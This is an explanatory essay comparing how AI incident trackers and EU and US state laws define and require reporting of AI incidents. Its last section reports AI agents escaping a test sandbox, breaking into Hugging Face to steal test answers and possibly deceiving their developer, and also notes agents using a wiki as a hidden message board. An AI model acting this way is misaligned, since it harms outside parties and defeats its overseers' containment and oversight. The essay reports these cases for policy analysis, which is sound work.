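# What Counts as an AI Incident, and Should Countries Share One Definition?

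## What do the public trackers count as an AI incident?

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system helps cause harm. Independent editors, researchers and an intergovernmental body keep public lists of such events, and several legislatures now require companies to report some of them. Nearly all of them use the term "AI incident" or something close to it, but they mean different things by it. An event recorded as an incident on one list can appear under another name on a second and be missing from a third.

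The idea of keeping such lists owes much to aviation. Airlines and regulators have archived and analyzed crashes and close calls for decades, and the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage. An incident is a less serious event that raised the risk of an accident, such as a cockpit fire that the crew puts out before it burns anyone. The US regulator, the FAA, keeps the two separate, and under its *Business Rules* its incident data system contains no accidents. Many aviation incidents are therefore near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. International aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international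 AI incident response* (2026).

People who track AI borrowed the word "incident" and changed its meaning, since in most AI incidents on the public lists, someone was harmed. They still hope for similar benefits, though. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists these as preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

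Definitions of an AI incident differ on four points. Breadth is the range of technologies and kinds of harm a definition covers. The harm threshold is how far an event must progress from possible harm to actual, severe harm before it counts. Causation is how directly the AI system must have caused the harm. Severity is how bad the harm must be, and whether worse events get a separate name.

### The AI Incident Database

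The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs, opened to the public in late 2020. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the database's short definition of an incident: "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) adds only that the harm may be to people, property or the environment.

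Much of the definition's reach comes from two words. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim or establish, and do not rule on it. A lawsuit accusing a company's chatbot of harming a child can go in before any court has heard it, with "allegedly" in the title. (If later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part, the editors may reclassify or remove the record.)

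"Implicated" sets a fairly loose standard of causation, since the AI system need not be the sole or even the main cause. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Malicious use counts, so a scam that relies on a cloned voice is included even if the cloning software worked as its makers intended. The same test excludes stories that merely mention AI. If a company collects employee data for an AI project and then leaks it through an ordinary access-control failure, Atherton and McGregor place the case outside the database's scope because AI had no role in the leak.

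The bar for severity is low. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, as can a narrowly avoided collision or a faulty court filing that someone later corrects. Editors leave out ordinary inconveniences such as a chatbot outage, even if thousands of users complain, unless the outage had some consequential effect, like interrupting emergency care.

A submission begins with a source, often a news article. The editor then works through five questions:

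- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did that system help produce the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

The editor also checks whether the event already has a record. If it does, the editor normally attaches a second article, or a later lawsuit or recall, to that record as another report and does not count a new incident.

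Near harm has a stricter meaning here than "near miss" does in ordinary speech. The system must have helped start a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. It usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard was built into the system.

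By 2022 the review queue contained many submissions that failed these tests but still seemed worth keeping. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a study showing that small alterations to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness, so there was no incident. They created a second category for such submissions, the "issue", which is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. They also introduced the "variant", a new incident that involves the same system as a known one and has similar causes and harms. They expected generative AI to produce a great many near-identical events, and developers could later use collections of variants as test sets.

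### Harms without a date

McGregor and colleagues themselves call their definition "eventy", meaning that a record needs something that happened to someone at some time. Much of the criticism of the database starts with this requirement. Often nobody knows when the event happened. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID with the two other trackers described below to get 9,001 incidents, and found a reported starting date for the harm in only 4,276 of them. For incidents that had both a reported starting date and a date given by a tracker, the tracker's date was a median of 117 days later.

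Some harms have no specific date because they build up gradually. A screening tool may slightly disadvantage one group over thousands of decisions, for example, and the evidence may be a statistical disparity with no identifiable victim. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a source with only this kind of evidence as an issue, rather than an incident, until someone can trace individual events. A class action over a particular deployment and particular decisions can still become an incident, so whether a diffuse harm counts depends partly on whether anybody has sued over it.

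Uneven reporting makes this worse. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) find that databases built on news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events covered in English and under-represent chronic and systemic harms. McGregor also co-wrote that paper, and he and Atherton concede in their guide that wealthy countries and prominent companies are over-represented too. Companies do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

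Trackers must also decide whether to count one event or many. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, treat this as a recurring difficulty, along with unclear dates, harms from exposing very large numbers of people, and uncertain reports. Mengesha and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries, with one case each. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve described individual people. Three were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of its users. The other three reported safety tests, which the current guide would usually exclude.

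The editors have responded with more categories and rules. A coordinated influence campaign and a notable episode within it can now have separate records, if both are useful and the editor links them. When there is no obvious victim, editors can tag "environmental quality" or "epistemic integrity" (roughly, people's ability to know what is true) as the thing harmed. The guide also directs editors to local and non-English sources and warns researchers against treating incident counts as safety rates. These changes probably do more to help people find and interpret records than to improve coverage. An aggregate study is still classed as an issue, so it isn't counted in the incident total.

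### Controversies as well as incidents

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope. Its initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so software need not be AI to qualify. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, which may explain why it includes controversies. AIAAIC particularly seeks cases of demonstrable harm, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, but it also seeks cases in which secrecy about a system, "actual or perceived", contributed to a controversy or backlash. A city that refuses to explain how it scores welfare claimants could therefore be listed even if nobody has shown that the scores harmed a claimant.

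*Not My Voice!* (2024) reports that AIAAIC sorts its entries into systems, incidents, issues and data, and that only the incidents include harms or hazards. An AIAAIC "issue" is therefore a concern that falls short of both. The AIID uses "issue" for hazards, so a researcher who adds up the "issues" in the two databases would be combining hazards with lesser concerns.

The AIAAIC repository also takes a broad view of harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), including AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall, used its entries to build a new classification in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. Their examples of harm include teenagers' addiction to social media feeds and the strain that data centers put on local water and energy. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) also notes that AIAAIC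 covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. Such harms tend to develop slowly and affect many people, which makes them the hardest to fit to the AIID's requirement that an incident involve an event. Because of its wider scope, AIAAIC's total includes disputes as well as injuries.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, requires actual harm. In the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

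- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In an AI hazard, the system "could plausibly lead" to an incident involving any of the same four harms, but no harm has happened. The OECD also defines two more severe grades of incident. A serious AI incident involves a death or a grave form of one of the listed harms. An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

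Under the OECD's definitions, every near miss is a hazard, because an event that nearly caused harm plausibly could have. Many hazards are not near misses, such as a flaw that nobody has exploited. The AIID counts near misses as incidents but not other hazards, while the OECD counts only harm that happened. The OECD is at least as permissive as the AIID on causation, because it sets no limit on what "indirectly" covers. It also attaches no probability to "plausibly". Because the OECD's definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, it can include slow harms that the AIID's cannot.

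Language models select the entries in the OECD's public tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, so how broadly these phrases apply in practice depends on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. One of OpenAI's models discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. For example, a group first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. The classification therefore depends partly on how journalists describe the event.

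Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar ones and merges those that match. Articles can be added to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A story that returns to the news months later, say because of a court ruling, may therefore be counted twice.

The monitor's mistakes are easy to find. In December 2025 an automatic system landed an aircraft safely after its cabin lost pressure, and the monitor listed this as an AI incident. According to the machine-written explanation in the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an incident includes AI use that leads to "harm or its prevention", but the OECD's definition doesn't mention prevention.

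The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has several more doubtful cases on a page of entries dated December 1, 2026. One "hazard" is a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that superintelligent AI could make asset prices collapse, which the AIID would exclude by default as speculation. Another is a plan to put a data center in orbit. The loss of farmland to data centers is listed as an incident, which at least arguably fits because the OECD's definition includes harm that AI causes "indirectly". Two entries seem to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them also includes a British test in which AI models broke into a simulated network.

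### What the totals add up to

| Tracker | Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | At least 1,510 numbered incidents | September 2026 | Harms and near harms, without issues |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues | September 2024 | AI, algorithms and automation |
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 entries | December 2, 2026 | Incidents and hazards together |

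The AIID figure is an inference from the database's own identifiers, which Allmendinger and colleagues keep. In their data, collected on September 1, an Instagram account takeover from April 2026 has the AIID number 1510. The true total may be slightly lower because mergers retire some numbers, or higher because of later additions. The AIAAIC count comes from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* and is two years old. More recently, Allmendinger and colleagues counted 2,872 separate incidents since 2016 in the AIID and AIAAIC combined, as of early September 2026.

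On these numbers the OECD's list is about thirteen times as long as the AIID's, even though the OECD has the stricter harm threshold for an incident. The listing of hazards explains part of the gap and automation explains much of the rest. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's entries for harm that had happened and for a real contribution from AI, grouped the repeats, and merged whatever the other two databases already had. That left 6,129 incidents. The monitor's full list at the time was somewhere between the 15,355 entries that the OECD showed in late May and the 19,533 of December, so roughly 60 to 70 percent of it dropped out. (A language model did this screening too, so the exact share is uncertain.)

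The growth in entries is also hard to interpret. The monitor gained about 4,200 entries between late May and early December, or about 22 a day, but the OECD's description of its method gives the rate as 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues point out that any such rise combines changes in how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Only an increase in the last would mean that AI systems had become more dangerous. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have recently fallen as a share of all AI news.

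### One patient under two definitions

The definitions can classify the same event differently. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. A man arrives with early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the tool ranks him near the bottom. A nurse looks at him, disagrees with the ranking and moves him up. He gets antibiotics in time and recovers fully, and a local newspaper runs the story.

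The AIID can list this as an incident because it is a specific event with an identifiable AI system, the low ranking put the man in danger, and a person outside the system prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definition it is an AI hazard, because the ranking could plausibly have led to an injury but did not. If his condition had worsened while he waited, it would have been an AI incident under both definitions.

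The AIID's answer, unlike the OECD's label, depends on whether the nurse counts as part of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows. If the hospital had designed the process so that a nurse must approve every ranking, an editor could reasonably decide that a built-in safeguard had worked as intended and that there was no near harm to record.

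Now suppose that no nurse catches the tool's mistakes. A year later, an audit finds that the tool ranked older patients too low and that they suffered more complications, but the auditors cannot say which patients were affected or on which days. This fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident because it is a series of events that led to injury. Under the AIID's guide, it would probably be recorded as an issue, because the source gives only an aggregate pattern. The AIID's definition is therefore wider than the OECD's in the case of the man whom the nurse saved, but narrower in the case of the patients in the audit.

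## Which AI incidents must companies report by law?

The EU and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted laws that require companies to report certain AI incidents. Unlike public trackers that rely on the news, these laws can also cover events that never made the news. Because companies risk penalties if they get it wrong, the laws have to define fairly precisely what to report. The EU requires reports of "serious incidents" and the states require reports of "critical safety incidents", and the two terms cover quite different events.

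### The EU's two duties

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a serious incident is any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
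- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses are absent from the list. The Act never defines a plain "incident" and attaches no duties to one.

Two separate duties use this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product. Providers report to the national authority where the incident happened. The deadlines, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

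- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for anything else

These deadlines are the latest a provider can report. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident, and the first report may be incomplete.

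Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The definition also fits them poorly because it refers to AI systems, whereas these companies provide models. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail. Its deadlines match those in Article 73, but it also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let whoever holds them run the model). Theft of weights is not among the four harms in the Act. The Commission has since published a reporting template for these providers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not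 an admission of wrongdoing.

### How the Commission reads "indirectly" and "serious"

The Act does not explain most of the definition's key words, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to explain them for high-risk systems. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred in its actual form without it, and a reasonable likelihood of this is enough. The system can also cause harm indirectly, through a person's actions. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The hospital case above is similar. It is not a serious incident because the nurse moved the man up in time, but it would have been if the low ranking had delayed his antibiotics and he had needed a longer stay in hospital.

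The Commission sets one limit on causation. The system must have been used as intended or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident must not have been caused by operators using it incorrectly and unexpectedly. The AI Incident Database has no such limit and counts malicious use.

The threshold for "serious" depends on the type of harm. For health it is fairly low: hospitalization counts, and so does medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness or lasting impairment. Some events that most people would call near misses therefore qualify. For property, the damage should generally stop the item from serving its purpose and should exceed 5% of its purchase price.

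For critical infrastructure, the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The Commission's examples include damage that requires physical rebuilding, contamination of soil or water, and the permanent loss of civil registries. If a faulty AI system blacked out a city for a day and engineers then restored the power, the blackout would probably not meet this test, although any resulting death would count under the first harm.

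The wording on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection by a hiring tool reportable. The Commission reads it more narrowly, counting only infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights "on a large scale". One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. But this reading covers less than the law as written, and an individual wronged by such a system may never appear in a report.

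### Incidents that other laws cover

The duty to report in Article 73 is narrower than the definition of a serious incident, which is meant to keep companies from having to report the same event twice. For medical devices that contain AI, companies must report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, because device law already covers injuries. If the hospital's ranking tool is legally a medical device, a death that it causes is a serious incident under the definition, but the provider reports it under the device rules.

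The same exception covers providers in the listed uses who already have equivalent reporting duties. In the Commission's view, this includes providers of AI that helps run electricity, water, gas and road traffic. These systems are the most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure, yet Article 73 would require reports about them only when they infringe rights. The draft's example is a system that manages power shortages using a stand-in for household income, and so cuts off poorer areas first. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft at all.

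A researcher who wanted to count AI-related deaths in Europe could therefore not rely on Article 73 reports, even if every company complied perfectly.

### What companies wanted changed

The Commission published its draft on September 26, 2025, and took comments until November 7. Before the consultation closed, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had broadly criticized the definition's vague terms.

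AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other financial firms, asks for objective criteria for "large scale" and points out that the draft seems to include single cases elsewhere. One of the draft's examples of indirect causation is indeed a single person who loses a loan because of a wrong credit score. AFME also found it confusing to combine "likely to be causal" with "indirect" without giving numbers. And it asked why organizations that use a system should have only 24 hours to tell its provider about a serious incident when the provider then has up to 15 days to report it. The obvious reason is that the provider often can't investigate until somebody tells it.

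AFME's largest request was a "report once" principle. It argued that financial, cybersecurity and data protection laws already cover every incident it could think of, so the exemption should extend to rights infringements too. I think most readers of those laws would agree that this goes too far. The data protection duty that AFME cites concerns breaches of personal data, but a credit model can discriminate against a neighborhood without leaking any data.

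BSA (2025), which represents business software companies, also opposed duplicate reports and warned against requiring a report "every time an AI model hiccups". The Act does not require this, because a malfunction counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. The worry is understandable, though, because the draft lists temporary downtime and drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and a company may not know at first whether one of them caused any of those harms.

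Researchers outside industry also responded. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published a longer version of its answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) because the official form allowed so few characters.

The Commission still seems not to have published a final version of the guidance, although the Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025. In the draft, the example for medical devices is blank, and the Commission promises to explain later how several overlapping duties fit together.

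### When Article 73 applies

Many older pages say Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. That date still appears to be formally correct, but the reporting duty probably binds very few companies so far.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter. Under the amended *Article 113*, provisions without their own start date apply from August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, therefore treats incident reporting as in force since that day for AI in regulated products.

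Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. On this reading, it is hard to name a provider that must file an Article 73 report today.

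Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, so the developers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents.

### From increased risk to actual harm in US state laws

The US state laws cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Their definitions of an incident have changed considerably since 2024, and the theft of a model's weights illustrates how. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a leading model but has not yet used them to hurt anybody.

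California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required companies to report within 72 hours any event of a listed kind that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The list included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, had a very similar list and the same deadline, but it defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Under both bills, a theft of weights would count if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which the theft of a leading model's weights quite plausibly would.

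California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, replaced this with the critical safety incident. There are four categories:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
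- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring

Only the first three require actual harm. For the fourth, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

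So the company would not have to report the stolen weights in California until somebody is hurt. The EU's voluntary code is closer to SB 1047 than California's current law is, because it would call for a report within five days.

SB 53 also treats injuries and financial losses very unevenly. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm as a result, that is a critical safety incident. If a model carries out a cyberattack on its own that costs $900 million but injures nobody, it probably isn't one, unless the model also deceived its developer.

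New York later amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. The reporting rules differ more:

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
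| New York, amended RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Probably January 1, 2027 |

The Illinois Senate Democrats are the source for the Illinois deadlines and recipients. The Illinois law's start date is a little uncertain. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and that the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits start separately. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 2028 as the start for many of the substantive duties. Incident reporting seems to be among the provisions that start in January 2027. As of early December 2026, California's is the only one of the three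 reporting duties in force.

No federal law uses California's definition. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss-of-control scenarios and scheming by a model, even if nobody is harmed. Federal guidance from October 2026 uses another term, "control incident", for significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

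### Why the states narrowed the definition

Politicians mostly defended these laws as a whole and said less on the record about the incident definition. In New York, the main stated reason was consistency with California. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the amended act as building on California's framework and giving the two states a common benchmark. A developer that works in both states can then apply one test for incidents, even if it has to send reports to different offices by different deadlines.

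The other reason is the burden of reporting. As BSA argued about the EU, regulators will find it harder to spot the events that matter if companies must report every minor problem. An "increased risk" is also harder to establish than an injury. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to decide within days whether a failed control had demonstrably raised the chance of a disaster that might never happen.

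This is a decent argument for a clearer definition, but not obviously for the one in SB 53. The theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and easy to describe, and a developer can report it without estimating any probabilities. The legislature could have kept that event on the list and dropped the vaguer ones.

### Are frontier developers the right companies to cover?

All three state laws apply to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which in California means more than 10^26 operations. Newsom made the best-known objection to this approach when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he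 signed SB 53, which also defines its scope by computing power.

The reporting rules have a gap for open models, whose weights anybody can download. If the developer used less computing power than the threshold, nobody has a duty to report what the model does. If the developer used more, it has the duty but may never hear about an incident, since the model runs on other people's computers.

AI agents that businesses deploy widely are another gap. A company that builds an agent on another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer under these laws. It may be the first to see the agent cause an injury, but it doesn't have to tell the state or even the model's developer. The EU's rules are better on this point, at least on paper, because organizations that use a high-risk system must inform its provider of a serious incident. That duty would not cover agents outside the high-risk categories.

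The argument for a narrow scope is that it limits the burden to a few companies that can afford it. California and Illinois both reserve most of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The scope of California's law, SB 53, was also meant to be provisional. According to the law's findings, smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, and a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year.

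The burden argument is strong for audits and published safety plans, which cost money every year even if nothing goes wrong, but it is weaker for incident reports. A small company would have to file only if its model had, for example, escaped control and injured somebody, and few people would then call a report excessive. The harder problem with a wider duty is probably that a business that rents access to a model may be unable to tell a loss of control from an ordinary bug.

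The EU and the states thus differ on all four of the points that separate the public trackers:

| | EU serious incident | SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Any AI system in the definition, but only some providers must report; harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Very large models; listed events such as theft of weights or failed controls | Frontier models; injury, catastrophic damage, or deception of the developer |
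| Harm threshold | Actual harm | Increased risk of critical harm | Actual harm, except for deception |
| Causation | Direct or indirect | The event must demonstrably increase the risk | Theft or loss of control must result in injury; for a catastrophe, the model must materially contribute |
| Severity | One death or serious injury; irreversible disruption; large-scale infringement of rights (in the draft guidance) | Possible harm on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage (SB 1047), or 100 casualties or $1 billion (RAISE Act) | One bodily injury after theft or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

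## Should an event count if nobody was hurt?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, got out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to. The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified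 its own models five days later.

The breach injured nobody, but it was more than a near miss, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and still had to deal with an intrusion. It did a fairly small amount of harm and suggested that much worse was possible. The main definitions disagree about such an event:

| Definition | Does it cover the breach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Yes | AI agents harmed a real company |
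| OECD: AI incident | Yes, according to its monitor | The monitor treats the disruption as actual harm |
| EU: serious incident | Disputed | OpenAI was testing the models, and none of the four listed harms clearly happened |
| California: critical safety incident | No, according to the state | No injury or catastrophe, and doubtful evidence of deception |
| US federal guidance: control incident | Yes | The agents broke their operator's limits without instruction |

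The event is easiest to classify under the AI Incident Database's criteria. The database's editors usually leave out safety tests, but this test reached a real company's servers.

The OECD's monitor lists the breach twice. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the agents stole no customer data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms and mentions stolen data. Both may be right, since the agents were after test answers, which may be the data they stole. The machine-written explanation in the first entry relies on the disruption of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Harm to property would fit better, because the OECD's definition refers to *critical* infrastructure, and few people would consider a model-sharing site critical.

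### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to.

The AI Act may not apply at all, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol has a duty to report serious incidents because that model is already released and available in Europe. This argument seems fairly strong for that model, but it would not apply to a future breach that involved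 only unreleased ones.

The other question is whether the breach caused one of the four harms in the Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says it arguably did not. It adds that the European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that this guidance isn't binding. For its reading of the Act, it links to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), but that article's subtitle describes the breach as reportable and raises doubts only about future incidents.

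Fischer and Presta have the stronger argument on the wording of the Act alone, unless the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious enough to count as harm to property. But OpenAI had another reason to report, because it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI appears to read its duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, describes two other events that the company did not formally report. In one, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. Independent security researchers revealed this and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that allegation. In the other, agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the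 wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case fits neither of the EU code's two categories, security breaches and serious harm.

The AI Office considers OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach insufficient. In October it formally requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them inadequate, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

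In early December the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies, though some news outlets already call this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission proceeds on that basis, it could penalize OpenAI without deciding whether the breach was a serious incident.

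### Why California did not require a report

The breach caused none of the harms that three of the four categories in California's SB 53 require, so it could count only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena split that category into three elements, all of which an event must meet.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This could well be deception, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends on intent, and that public reports did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

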